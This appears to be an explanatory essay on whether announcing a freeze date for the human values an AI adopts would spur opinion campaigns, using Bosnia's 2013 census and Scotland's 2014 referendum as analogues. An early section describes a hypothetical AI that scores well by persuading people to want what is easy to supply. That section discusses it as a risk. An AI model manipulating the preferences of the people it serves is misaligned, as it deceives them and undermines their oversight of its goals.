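# Opinion campaigns before an announced freeze of human values for AI

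## Why a freeze date for human values might provoke campaigns

A value freeze is a rule that an AI's goals come from human values as they stood on one date, the freeze date, regardless of later changes. The snapshot is the record of values taken on that date, whether from surveys, writings, behaviour or models of people's minds. Some writers on AI safety have discussed such rules as a protection, because an AI far better than any human at persuasion could otherwise lead the people it serves to want whatever is easiest to supply.

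The protection may create a new problem, because political movements, companies and governments that learn the freeze date in advance have a reason to change what the public believes before it arrives. An organised effort to do so is a pre-freeze campaign.

### Goals that depend on what people value

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that any short list of moral principles written as goals for an AI would leave out most of what people care about. Humans have hundreds of psychological drives. An AI with tolerable copies of ten of them would disregard the rest, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

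In value learning, designers give an AI the goal "do what humans value, whatever that turns out to be" and leave it to work out what those values are from evidence about people. This way, they don't have to list human values or settle moral philosophy first.

People's values change, and a powerful AI would help change them. Suppose the people of a town care a great deal about a clean river, which is hard to deliver, and a little about a new game, which is easy. An AI scored on the town's satisfaction next year could clean the river, or it could persuade the townspeople to care more about the game and then provide it. Persuasion may well score higher, and it breaks no instruction, because the townspeople end up with what they want.

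The AI's goal was "satisfy the town" throughout, and only the town changed. Theorists usually expect a capable agent to guard its goals against change, because a different goal looks like a loss when judged by its current one, but that doesn't help when the goal stays the same.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem. It adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. The reward function represents a person's preferences and can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. The paper finds that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward an AI for influencing users in ways they may not want. It also compares eight definitions of AI alignment with a person whose preferences change, and finds that each either leans towards unwanted influence or makes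 the AI too cautious.

If V(t) is what people value at time t, an AI that aims to satisfy V(t) can influence people now and so change V(t) later. A freeze closes this loophole by replacing V(t) with V(T), where T is a date before the AI begins to act, so nothing the AI does can change the standard. However, no change of mind after T counts either, including changes that people would be glad to have made.

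### Forms the freeze could take

Yudkowsky's own proposal tries to fix the starting point without that drawback. It starts from what people want now and extrapolates what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to humanity. The AI works out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and so on, and acts where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree.

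The people in question are those alive when the AI runs, or in Yudkowsky's words "humanity's billions as they exist today". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, defends this choice on mostly practical grounds. It argues that living people are a simple group to define, that the group includes everyone in the current political process, and that the dead cannot object to being left out. Animals need not be included separately, because if most people would care about animals on reflection, those people's extrapolated wishes will protect them. On the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Aligned to whom?* also recommends all living humans, as a default that people who disagree could settle on, without calling it ideal.

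Arbital also rejects the alternative of having the AI predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and adopt that, because the AI would itself have shaped the answer.

Coherent extrapolated volition would only partly freeze human values. Yudkowsky describes it as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes may rewrite or discard. It should also leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have yet to make. The date fixes the set of minds from which the extrapolation starts, and this is the part a campaigner could influence.

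A blunter version would use human values as they stood just before the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. There is plenty of evidence about these values, because the recent past left behind the internet, a mass of video and many other records. An alternative is to ask what people would value in a world where AI had never influenced them, but nobody can survey people in a hypothetical world. The objection to using pre-superintelligence values is that they would be naive about later technology. People of the 2020s have had little or no experience of genetically engineered children or of human minds running on computers, so they have hardly begun to form considered views about them. Their opinions would be a poor guide once these technologies existed, and would become a worse one with each decade.

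The strictest form is a technical scheme with the name question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI. It works like this:

1. Before doing anything else, the AI produces a large file of random text and sends it to a user's computer. This file is the "question".
2. The user thinks for a day and sends back a file, the "answer". Until then the AI does nothing.
3. The AI then takes its goal from a hypothetical: what would the user have answered if the question had been a different one?

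The different question might be a request for a formula that scores possible outcomes according to human values (a utility function). One day is too short to write this formula, so the scheme allows a long chain of imagined days, each starting with the notes from the day before, until one ends with a finished formula. The random text only marks which stretch of the past the AI should reason about. That stretch is over before the AI begins to pursue its goal, so the AI cannot manipulate the user to get an easier answer. The snapshot is of one person on one day, although the scheme could draw on several people.

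A freeze date protects human values only from an AI that starts work after it, because that AI cannot change what people valued earlier. A church, a company or an intelligence service that knows the date can try to change those values beforehand, and so can anyone using the persuasive AI systems that exist by then. With QACI, the target would be the user or the process that selects the user, and with coherent extrapolated volition it would be the world's population.

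A freeze also gives campaigners more reason to persuade people before the date. The losers of an election can try again at the next one, but a campaign that wins at a value freeze has its result last for as long as the AI keeps its goals, even if everyone changes their mind the following year.

### Campbell's law

A similar worry is well known in social science as Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who presented a version of the argument in Hungary in 1974. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

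One of Campbell's examples is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, which some American jurisdictions used to judge their police departments. A department could improve its rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after officers had solved the case. This distorted the figure but left the treatment of criminals much the same. Campbell also described an effect on punishment, drawing on the work of Jerome Skolnick. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

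Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and was confident of the law only for the United States, so "law" is too strong a word. Even so, two passages in the paper describe situations close to a value freeze. One compares voting with census-taking in Chicago. People trusted the census but distrusted the voting figures, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. If that is correct, the honesty of today's opinion surveys is weak evidence of how honest a snapshot would be, because most people have no reason to lie to a pollster whose figures decide nothing.

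In the other passage, Campbell predicted that once residents knew officials were using opinion surveys to judge local services, political organisations would campaign to get respondents to answer in the desired way, "just as there are campaigns to influence the vote".

A campaign before the freeze might have two effects, which correspond to the two halves of Campbell's law. It might lead people to misreport their beliefs in order to influence a count, or it might change what they actually believe or value.

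Misreporting is the easier of the two to deal with, at least in principle, because a snapshot can draw on more than what people say. It can use how they spend their money, what they write to friends and how they behave when they think nothing is at stake. Yudkowsky allows for an AI working from a complete readout of a person's brain state. More accurate measurement would make false answers less effective.

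More accurate measurement does not help when a campaign has really changed people's views. Someone who has been persuaded will give the new view to a pollster, act on it in private and show it in a brain scan, so an accurate snapshot would include it. The change is not obviously corruption, since people also change their minds for good reasons, and a campaign may supply them. Extrapolation might reverse some of the change, for instance where a conviction rests on a factual error, but the record alone would not show whether someone reached a view by reflection or an advertiser planted it the month before.

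### The motive to fight over an AI's goals

Yudkowsky saw a related danger in 2004. If whoever builds the first superintelligence can give it their own values, everyone else has a reason to fight them for the position. One aim of his proposal was to remove that reason. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building the AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would not do it. He might accept advice to distrust his present opinions, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice. Each side can accept this procedure while expecting it to vindicate its own view.

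Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between the two, but both could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence. Arbital concedes that agreement is easier while nobody has seen the answer.

Yudkowsky asked whether AI projects that shared his caution would still have anything to fight over under this proposal, and replied that he did not know. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more modestly that the proposal reduces the incentive to fight, because the builders get little more say than anyone else, but that some motive remains. He also treats it as an outline that leaves open who counts as part of humanity. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that equal weight for every living person is only one possible rule,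 and that others could make a case for weighting people by their present influence or for counting the dead. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which makes them a poor way to win those people's cooperation.

These arguments concern the fight over who controls the AI and whose values go into it. A pre-freeze campaign is a fight over what those values are, and Yudkowsky's solution does less to prevent it and may even encourage it. When a builder's values decide the outcome, a rival has to capture or stop the builder, but when everyone's values count, a rival can influence the outcome by changing anyone's. The strength of the temptation depends on what the rival expects extrapolation to do. A movement has little reason to campaign if it is certain that all informed people would come to agree with it. It has more reason if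 it suspects its support would not survive reflection, or if it believes the end point depends on where people start.

### The prediction, link by link

The claim that an announced freeze date would lead to the manipulation of an AI's goals is a chain of four links:

1. Organised actors mobilise because of the date.
2. Their efforts change convictions, and not merely recorded answers.
3. The change is still present on the freeze date.
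4. The change alters what the AI does.

The chain breaks if any link fails, so someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent. Even if only the first link held, years of propaganda aimed at a deadline would be bad for a society.

The third link concerns persistence, the share of a persuasive effect that remains after a stated time. A campaign to change a society needs a permanent effect, but a campaign before a value freeze needs one that lasts only until the snapshot. Short-lived persuasion would therefore be enough, provided the campaigner could time it. If people drift back to their old opinions a month after the snapshot, the AI will go on serving the opinions they have dropped.

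The fourth link depends on how the AI combines the preferences it finds. In Yudkowsky's account, the strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Under these rules, campaigners would benefit from strengthening existing supporters' preferences as well as winning new supporters. They would also find it easier to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, because prevention requires less agreement. Yudkowsky had made these rules optional before he finished the paper, so they show only how much campaigners' incentives would depend on details that nobody has settled.

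No AI developer or government appears to have announced a value freeze, and it is doubtful that any could carry one out. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the question of whose values to use moot for now, on the ground that nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI, and Arbital considers coherent extrapolated volition far too hard a target for a first attempt at machine superintelligence. There has therefore been no pre-freeze campaign to study, and all the evidence on the prediction comes from analogous cases, where people knew in advance that a count, vote or consultation was coming and that something would depend on it. These cases can test the first three links fairly directly. On the fourth, they can show only whether a change in opinion altered an official result, not whether it would alter an AI's goals.

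## Bosnia and Herzegovina's 2013 census: campaigns over recorded identity

In October 2013 Bosnia and Herzegovina held its first census since 1991. The authorities had announced the date well in advance, the form asked people for their ethnicity, religion and language, and political power depended on the size of each ethnic group. This is probably the closest real case to a snapshot taken at a freeze date, although an ethnic identity differs from a moral value and may be harder to change.

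The political scientist Donald Horowitz wrote in 1985 that in deeply divided societies "the census is an election", because groups set out to win it. Cooley applied this remark to Bosnia in *To be a Bosniak or to be a citizen?* (2019). In late 2017, four years after the count, Cooley interviewed 17 people who had taken part in the campaigns or the wider census process; the study also drew on campaign materials and media coverage. The interviews are good evidence of what the organisers wanted and how they worked, but they can't show how many people answered differently because of the campaigns.

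### What depended on the count

The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people and displaced around half the population. The constitution it set out names three "constituent peoples": the Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, the Serbs, who are mostly Orthodox, and the Croats, who are mostly Catholic. Each people has one member of the three-person presidency and five seats in the upper house of the state parliament. Everyone else, including Roma and people who reject ethnic labels, is classed under "Others" and has no guaranteed place in either body. Most power lies with two self-governing halves of the country, the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation.

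Ethnic quotas also apply within each half. In Republika Srpska, Serbs head eight of the 16 ministries, Bosniaks five and Croats three. This division reflects the population of 1991, but Serbs now make up far more than half of the people there. *Don't believe the Hype*, by the think tank ESI, reports that the Federation's upper house has 17 seats for each constituent people and seven for Others. The 2013 census counted about 57,000 Serbs and 102,000 Others in the Federation, so Serbs had more than twice as many seats as Others despite being the smaller group.

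Serb politicians wanted an early census because they expected it to confirm their majority in Republika Srpska. Croat politicians feared that a share below 10 per cent would weaken their claim to equal status. Bosniak politicians feared that the figures would make the results of wartime ethnic cleansing official. These disagreements delayed the census law until February 2012, by which time the European Union had made it a condition of closer ties.

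Nobody knew exactly what the census results would change. Perry (2015) compared the laws that set ethnic quotas for public jobs in *The 2013 Bosnia and Herzegovina Census* and found that they contradicted one another. The state's civil service law refers to the "last" census, while the border service law refers to the 1991 census. The Federation's constitution keeps the 1991 figures until refugees have finished returning, but politicians have never agreed on how to tell when that has happened. The campaigns therefore began while the stakes were still partly unclear, which suggests that a value freeze could provoke campaigns before anyone has decided how an AI would use the snapshot.

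### The campaigns

The largest campaign took its name from its slogan, *Bitno je biti Bošnjak* ("It is important to be Bosniak"). Its organisers formed a coalition in August 2012, six months after the census law and eight months before the count was due in April 2013. The authorities later postponed the count to October. Sejfudin Tokić, a politician and activist, coordinated the coalition. One member told Cooley that more than 100 organisations eventually joined, some of them in North America. A second coalition, Foundation Census 2013, brought together five Bosniak institutions, including the country's official Islamic organisation. The largest Bosniak party, the SDA, also supported the cause.

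The campaigners gave people a script with three answers: "I am Bosniak, my religion is Islam, my language is Bosnian." They put up banners outside mosques and handed out leaflets. In one video, men tore tape from their mouths and recited the script. In another, a boy in combat trousers complained to his sisters that someone had called him a Bosnian. Supporters made many videos and banners without instructions, and one leader learned of them only by searching for the slogan online after the census.

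The campaign had to compete with two other words, "Muslim" and "Bosnian". Yugoslav censuses had used "Muslim" as the name of a nationality since 1971, and many older people still used it. A Bosniak assembly had adopted the name "Bosniak" only in 1993, and the 2013 census was the first to offer it. "Bosnian" can describe anyone from the country. A member of the coalition told Cooley that it was "very logical" for people who loved Bosnia to choose this word, but that they would give up the rights of a constituent people by doing so.

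Other campaigners appealed to memories of the war. *Memory and the uses of wartime past in contemporary Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Armakolas and Maksimovic, 2015) collects statements from the year before the count. One writer called it "self-genocide" for Bosniaks to divide themselves among several names. Another wrote that any Bosniak who declared as Bosnian would share a page of history with the perpetrators of the Srebrenica massacre. The collection includes radical magazines as well as mainstream bodies, so it shows how extreme the rhetoric became but not what a typical household heard.

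Serb and Croat leaders also told people how to answer, though less prominently. The Catholic archbishop Vinko Puljić wrote to his clergy that Catholics had a "moral duty" to declare their religion. The main Bosnian Croat party asked Croats to declare themselves Croats, Catholics and speakers of Croatian. Croatia's president and prime minister visited Croat areas to stress the importance of the census. Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, told Serbs to name Serbian as their mother tongue.

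A civic campaign opposed all of this. Many of its members would have preferred a census without questions about identity, but the law already required these questions, so they concentrated on the wording. The draft form had boxes for "Bosniak", "Croat" and "Serb", and only people who chose "Other" could write in their own answer. The boxes for religion and language were underneath in the same order, with "Islamic" and "Bosnian" below "Bosniak". The activists thought this layout pushed people towards one of three combinations of ethnicity, religion and language.

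The activists complained to the International Monitoring Operation, which European institutions and the Bosnian government had set up for the census. They cited United Nations guidance that people should be free to describe their own ethnicity, and published examples of more open forms from abroad. The monitors raised the case with politicians, and in July 2012 the statistics agency published a new draft with an empty text box directly after each question, above the tick boxes. Bieber (2012) noted in *An unexpected count* that the new form also let people choose more than one national identity and describe themselves as atheist or agnostic. Serb politicians also got a question added on whether people considered themselves citizens of Republika Srpska or the Federation.

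As the census approached, the civic groups mostly told people that they were free to answer as they liked, without recommending an answer. But some of their members hoped that a large number of "Bosnians", perhaps larger than the number of Croats, would strengthen the case for a new constitution.

### Results, and the missing baseline

The ethnic campaigns got the result they wanted. The figures for 1991 come from Armakolas and Maksimovic and those for 2013 from Cooley.

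| Answer | 1991 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim (1991) or Bosniak (2013) | 43.5% | 50.1% |
| Serb | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| Croat | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| All others, including people who did not declare | 7.9% | 3.7% |

The civic campaign won people more freedom in how they identified themselves on the census form, but only 1.3 per cent called themselves "Bosnian" or "Bosnian and Herzegovinian", according to *Postmortem on a Stillborn Census* (Hayden, 2020).

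A year earlier the authorities had held a small pilot census, and the newspaper *Dnevni list* reported that 35 per cent of respondents had declared themselves Bosnian or Herzegovinian. If that figure were right and the sample representative, the ethnic campaigns would have had a very large effect within a year.

The pilot can't support this conclusion. Bieber warned at the time that the figures were unofficial, that they might not cover all the places in the pilot and that the pilot had not been designed to be representative, although he thought it might still indicate a trend. People Cooley interviewed thought a journalist had most likely made up the number, and Perry calls the leaks unfounded. The report still alarmed Bosniak organisers, while the civic campaigners did little to correct a story that suited them. It did not start the main Bosniak campaign, which was already about three months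 old.

The 1991 census is not a good baseline either. By 2013, war and emigration had changed who lived in the country, "Bosniak" had replaced "Muslim" as an ethnic name, and Yugoslavia, with which 5.5 per cent of people had identified in 1991, no longer existed.

### Changed identities or changed answers

Some people clearly treated filling in the form as a political act. A member of Foundation Census 2013 told Cooley that he would identify as "whatever they put in front of me" if Croats and Serbs did too. Emir Suljagić, a Srebrenica survivor, planned to declare himself Bosnian but urged Bosniaks in Republika Srpska to declare as Bosniaks. A civic activist had friends in public-sector jobs who wrote "Bosniak" because they feared discrimination or dismissal. The civic organisation Zašto ne? ("Why not?") received more than 850 complaints about the census, some about pressure over the identity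 questions. These cases show that some people gave strategic answers, but not how common this was.

Hayden argues that the campaigns created very little. More than 96 per cent of the people counted chose one of the three constituent peoples, and about 99 per cent of those gave the religion and language that usually go with their choice. International monitors noticed that most people answered the identity questions spontaneously and attributed this to the campaigns. Hayden thinks the uniformity of the answers shows that the groups were already stable and that people cared about them. The answers alone fit both explanations, because the campaigners had asked for exactly this combination.

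Elections help to decide between them. Parties that draw their votes from a single ethnic group have won almost all the votes in Bosnia since 1990, long before anyone campaigned about the census. In *Does Džeko Live in Bosnia and Herzegovina?*, Žíla and Čermák (2021) used votes for ethnic parties in 2014 to estimate the size of each group indirectly, and their estimates largely matched the census. If many people had written "Bosniak" on the form but thought of themselves as something else, one might expect a weaker match.

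The test is limited because a person can vote for an ethnic party for the same strategic reasons that led them to choose an ethnic label. It also can't distinguish a voter who says "Bosniak" from one who says "Muslim", since both may support the SDA. Most plausibly, the campaigns helped settle which name an existing community would use on the form and kept an unknown number of its members from choosing "Bosnian". There is little sign that they changed what people believed.

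### Who counted as a resident

Žíla and Čermák found that the census appeared to substantially overstate the number of Bosniaks and Croats who had returned to Republika Srpska, and the number of Croats in the country as a whole. This was probably because campaigners had also tried to change who was counted.

The law limited the census to people who usually lived in Bosnia. Bosniak organisations nevertheless encouraged emigrants to take part, arguing that war had driven many of them out and that refugees had a right to return. The SDA invited people to register where they had lived in 1991. Media reports described organisations paying for trips home, but emigrants did not need to travel, because any adult in a household could answer for absent relatives.

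A rumour that emigrants might lose their property if they missed the census helped the effort. Cooley's interviewees, one of whom belonged to the rival civic campaign, did not blame the Bosniak campaign for the rumour. However, Hayden quotes advice from the foundation's website that emigrants should not register as long-term absentees, partly because their property might then become the subject of "speculations". Hayden calls this warning false.

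The monitors estimated that the census had overcounted the population by 4.6 per cent nationally, but by 16.5 per cent in Brčko, a small separate district that links the two parts of Republika Srpska and had great strategic importance in the war. Even recording each person's identity honestly would not have prevented this distortion. A snapshot of human values would have the same weakness if its makers had to decide who belonged to the population.

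Because of this problem, the contest continued for almost three years after the last form was completed. The form also asked where people worked or studied, and in 2013 the monitors recommended using these answers to detect emigrants who had registered as residents. A year later they recommended a simpler rule that ignored the answers. By their figures, the simpler rule left the residence of about 207,000 people unclear, while the stricter 2013 rule left about 272,000 unclear. Republika Srpska's statisticians wanted the stricter rule, which would leave out more Bosniaks and Croats.

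Shortly before the legal deadline in summer 2016, the director of the state statistics agency imposed the simpler rule and published the results. Republika Srpska rejected them and published its own. In *Open book on Census*, the Republika Srpska Institute of Statistics pointed out that the law gave the international monitors no role in verifying the results. The state's figures for Republika Srpska include 14 per cent more Bosniaks, 11 per cent more Croats and 3 per cent more Serbs than Republika Srpska's own figures. The country still has two official results, each valid in only one half of the country.

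Politicians then argued over which census to use. In December 2018 the Central Election Commission decided that the 2013 figures should determine the election of delegates to the Federation's upper house. The SDA, which had worked hard for a high Bosniak count in 2013, wanted to keep using the 1991 figures until refugees had finished returning. There has been no later census to show whether people would still give the same answers, and by August 2020 preparations for one planned for 2023 had barely begun. Even if people's answers have changed, seats are allocated by the recorded shares until someone replaces them.

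### Northern Ireland, where the count decided less

The Bosnian case alone isn't enough to establish that the quotas caused the campaigns, because a country so soon after a war might have fought over any census. Cooley (2020), in *Consociationalism and the politics of the census*, therefore compared it with Northern Ireland, adding 12 interviews there. In both places, groups that were once in violent conflict share power. The Bosnian constitution names the groups and guarantees their positions, whereas in Northern Ireland seats in the Assembly and most ministerial posts depend on how many votes each party wins. Cooley proposed that groups have a reason to campaign over a census when their shares of power are guaranteed, but not when those shares are won in elections.

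The evidence broadly supported it. Northern Ireland's censuses ask about religion, which people treat as a guide to whether someone is a unionist or a nationalist, but politicians there have said little about how to answer. Nationalists boycotted the 1971 and 1981 censuses, but no campaign like the Bosnian ones has accompanied recent censuses. When statisticians added a question on national identity in 2011, politicians showed almost no interest until the results came out.

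Northern Ireland and Bosnia differ in many other ways. Northern Ireland has asked about religion since 1861 and takes a census every ten years, while in Bosnia the Bosniak label was new and 22 years had passed since the previous count. Bosniak campaigners wanted official recognition of their name as well as political power. Bosnia's separate statistical offices also gave politicians more opportunities to block or dispute the results. With only two cases, a comparison can't isolate the effect of the quotas from these other differences. Better evidence that the quotas mattered comes from the Bosnian campaigners, who told Cooley that people who declared as Bosnians would lose the rights of a constituent people.

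Northern Ireland is the hardest case for the proposition, because a great deal there does depend on population shares. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 requires the British government to hold a referendum on Irish unity if a majority for it appears likely, and politicians and newspapers study each census for signs of a Catholic majority. Mitchel McLaughlin of Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, proposed that the census ask people which country they wanted to belong to. The head of the statistical service replied that censuses tend to record facts and avoid questions about attitudes. But religion is a poor substitute for such a question. In 2011, 45 per cent of people had a Catholic background, but only about a quarter described themselves as exclusively Irish.

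Nationalists in Northern Ireland did not campaign for a high Catholic count, though they might have been expected to. One reason, a member of the census advisory group told Cooley, was that a narrow Catholic majority could trigger a referendum that nationalists would then lose. A favourable census would only open the way to a vote, and persuading people to tick a box would not win it. A value freeze would be more like the Bosnian quotas, because the AI would act on the recorded values without asking people again.

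## Scotland's 2014 independence vote: a long campaign that changed lasting opinion

The Bosnian campaigns seem to have affected what people wrote on a form more than what they believed. Scotland's independence referendum is a better test of whether a campaign towards a known date can change what people believe, because researchers had asked Scots the same question about independence since 1999 and continued after the vote. On 18 September 2014, 55.3 per cent of voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom and 44.7 per cent to leave. The campaign for independence lost, but every later survey with the same question has found more support for independence than any survey before the vote.

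### Two years' notice

The Scottish National Party (SNP), which wants independence, won a majority in the Scottish Parliament in 2011 without needing a surge in support for independence. *25 years of devolution in Scotland* (Curtice and Birtwistle, 2025) reports that the SNP won the votes of 41 per cent of people who preferred devolution, meaning a Scottish parliament within the UK. In October 2012 the British and Scottish governments signed the Edinburgh Agreement, which cleared the way for a referendum. The date was announced in March 2013, 18 months before the vote.

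Two campaign organisations, Yes Scotland and Better Together, had launched by the summer of 2012, before the UK and Scottish governments had agreed the terms of the vote. Davidson, in *A Scottish Watershed*, describes the Yes side as a social movement at least as much as a national one. The Scottish government published a 650-page white paper on independence, and Holyrood's *The state of independence* reports 20,000 downloads on the first day. In the last days before the vote, the leaders of the three main UK parties signed what became known as the Vow, a promise of further powers for Scotland if it voted No.

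As in Bosnia, the wording of the question mattered. The Scottish government proposed "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?", but the Electoral Commission judged this leading, so the ballot paper asked "Should Scotland be an independent country?" *The Referendum that Changed a Nation* (Henderson, Johns and colleagues, 2022) points out that people lean slightly towards "yes" in any yes-or-no survey question.

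Supporters of independence presented the vote as a "once in a generation opportunity" (quoted in Newsio, 2024). That description was not binding, and in March 2017 Nicola Sturgeon, by then Scotland's first minister, called for a second referendum. In *Scottish independence polling*, the blogger WorldbyStorm (2026) quotes an Ipsos poll in which 45 per cent of Scots wanted another vote within five years. Unlike campaigners before a value freeze, campaigners in 2014 could therefore hope for another chance, however distant.

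### Support before and after the vote

In most years, the Scottish Social Attitudes survey offers a random sample of adults five choices: independence inside or outside the European Union, a Scottish parliament within the UK with or without tax powers, or no Scottish parliament. The table combines the two forms of independence. The figures to 2023 come from *How Brexit has changed Scotland's constitutional debate* (Curtice, 2024), the 2024 figure from Curtice and Birtwistle, and the dates from the website What Scotland Thinks.

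| Survey | Interviews ended | Chose independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | November 2012 | 23% |
| 2013 | October 2013 | 29% |
| 2014 | August 2014 | 33% |
| 2015 | January 2016 | 39% |
| 2016 | December 2016 | 46% |
| 2017 | February 2018 | 45% |
| 2019 | March 2020 | 51% |
| 2021 | October 2021 | 52% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 48% |
| 2024 | October 2024 | 47% |

Support for independence was at its lowest around the time of the Edinburgh Agreement, so rising support did not cause the referendum. Support then grew as the vote approached, and Curtice and Birtwistle conclude that the decision to hold the referendum led to a lasting increase.

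Support for independence rose ten points from 2012 to the summer of 2014, but 2012 was an unusually low year. Support had averaged about 28 per cent since 1999 and had reached 35 per cent in 2005, so the 33 per cent of summer 2014 was still within the normal range. Support was not clearly above that range until the first survey after the vote. The summer 2014 interviews did not cover the last weeks of the campaign, when support may have risen further. Even so, a survey on the day of the vote might have missed much of the eventual change.

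The effects of political advertising usually fade quickly, but none of this increase had faded a year after the vote. YouGov's *Over a decade, little has changed*, which used a different measure, also suggests that the increase lasted. It found in 2024 that people with a voting intention would reject independence by 56 per cent to 44, almost exactly the 2014 result. The two surveys differ on whether support rose further after the referendum, but neither shows it returning to its pre-campaign level.

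More people changed their minds than the totals show. In the YouGov survey, 18 per cent of people who had voted Yes in 2014 would now vote No, and 11 per cent of No voters had moved the other way. These shifts nearly cancelled out because there were more No voters in 2014. Younger people who had since reached voting age leaned towards Yes. A campaign can have a lasting effect on a population even when many of the people it persuaded later change their minds.

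Opinion probably did change, rather than people misreporting their views. No official decision depended on the survey answers, so people had little to gain by giving false ones. They also voted in line with their views. Fieldhouse and Prosser found that about 90 per cent of Yes voters chose the SNP in the 2015 general election, including most of those who had still intended to vote Labour early in 2014. Green and Prosser place the move from Labour to the SNP between June and September 2014, the last months of the campaign. Those who voted No barely changed party over the same period.

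### Who switched, and why

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, so it can show which people changed their minds, while repeated surveys of new samples can't. In *Plus ça change?*, Fieldhouse compared the answers that around 6,000 people in the British Election Study's panel gave in February and June 2014. About 87 per cent gave the same answer both times. Few switched directly between Yes and No, and most of the movement was into or out of "don't know". About 25 per cent of people who were undecided in February had moved to Yes by June, and 18 per cent had moved to No.

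If the remaining undecided voters had split in the same proportions, No would have won by 56 per cent to 44. The result three months later was within a point of this, so the final stage of the campaign may have changed the balance very little.

The Scottish Referendum Study interviewed 4,849 people in the four weeks before the vote and went back to most of them just afterwards. Henderson and Mitchell (2015), in *The Scottish Question, Six Months On*, found only 48 who had switched from Yes to No and 45 from No to Yes. Asked about the televised debates, 64 per cent said their minds were already made up, and 1.4 per cent said a debate had changed their minds completely.

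The few late switchers gave different reasons depending on which way they moved. Among 40 who moved to Yes, 44 per cent mentioned distrust of Westminster, the Conservatives or the anti-EU party UKIP, and 29 per cent mentioned the negativity of the No side. Among 41 who moved to No, 48 per cent cited economic risk or uncertainty. These groups are too small for precise percentages, but the economy was also important in the larger panel, where Fieldhouse found that expectations about the national economy and personal finances were the best predictors of a switch to Yes.

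However, those expectations hardly changed between the two interviews. Curtice (2014) reported that in the 2013 Scottish Social Attitudes survey, 30 per cent thought independence would make the economy better and 34 per cent thought it would make the economy worse. In the first group, 78 per cent intended to vote Yes, compared with 5 per cent in the second. The following year, Curtice said in Research Live's *Scottish referendum campaign divides opinion* that support had grown only because people who already thought independence would be beneficial had become more willing to vote for it. On this account, the campaign brought people's votes into line with beliefs they already held. Neither panel can explain the earliest stage, the rise from 23 to 29 per cent between 2012 and 2013, because both began after it.

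### Constitutional preferences changed more than values

Curtice and Birtwistle find the same pattern when they compare support for independence with deeper attitudes. A growing sense of Scottish identity does not explain the rise in support, because national identity moved in the opposite direction during the campaign. The proportion who felt equally Scottish and British rose from 23 per cent in 2011 to a record 32 per cent in 2014, while the proportion who felt only or mainly Scottish fell below half for the only time in the series. This shift did not last either, and by 2024 only 22 per cent felt equally Scottish and British.

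Left-right values changed little. On Curtice and Birtwistle's scale, which is based on five questions about inequality and the power of business, Scotland has nearly always been slightly to the left of England. The gap widened from about two points out of 100 in the 2000s to five in the 2010s, but returned to two by 2023. On a second scale, which measures attitudes to authority and social conformity, Scotland moved nine points in a liberal direction between 2000 and 2024. This is a large change, but England moved just as far without an independence campaign.

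But these attitudes became more closely linked to support for independence. In 2010, 44 per cent of people who called themselves "Scottish, not British" wanted independence, rising to 66 per cent by 2015. Among those who felt wholly or mainly British, the figure rose only from 7 to 14 per cent. The gap in support between the most left-wing third of Scots and the most right-wing third grew from 11 points in 2012 to 28 in 2015. The Yes campaign had argued that an independent Scotland would be more equal, which probably appealed most to people who already cared about equality. Some people may instead have adjusted their identity to match their vote. Surveys that use a new sample each year can't rule this out.

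The effect of such a campaign on a value freeze would therefore depend on what the snapshot recorded. The Scottish campaign would have changed a record of general values, such as concern about inequality, very little, and a record of what people wanted done much more. This suggests that the second kind of record would be easier to influence, though a designer might think it safer because it requires less interpretation by the AI.

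### Austerity and Brexit

Government spending cuts during the campaign could also explain the rise in support for independence, but fit poorly with its timing. In 2011, 68 per cent of Scots thought the general standard of living had fallen, yet support for independence was only 23 per cent the following year. By 2016, 36 per cent thought living standards had fallen, and support for independence had doubled to 46 per cent.

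Austerity may still have made the Yes campaign more persuasive. *Sticking to the union* argues that the weak economic recovery made it harder for the No side to claim that the UK offered economic security. The distrust of Westminster among late switchers to Yes is consistent with this explanation. But there is no comparable case of a Scotland that had the cuts without a referendum, so nobody can say how much support the campaign would have won in a stronger economy.

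The Scottish government's popularity is a weaker explanation. Trust in the government to act in Scotland's interests fell from a peak of 73 per cent in 2015 to 47 per cent by 2023, according to Curtice and Birtwistle, but support for independence rose over the same years.

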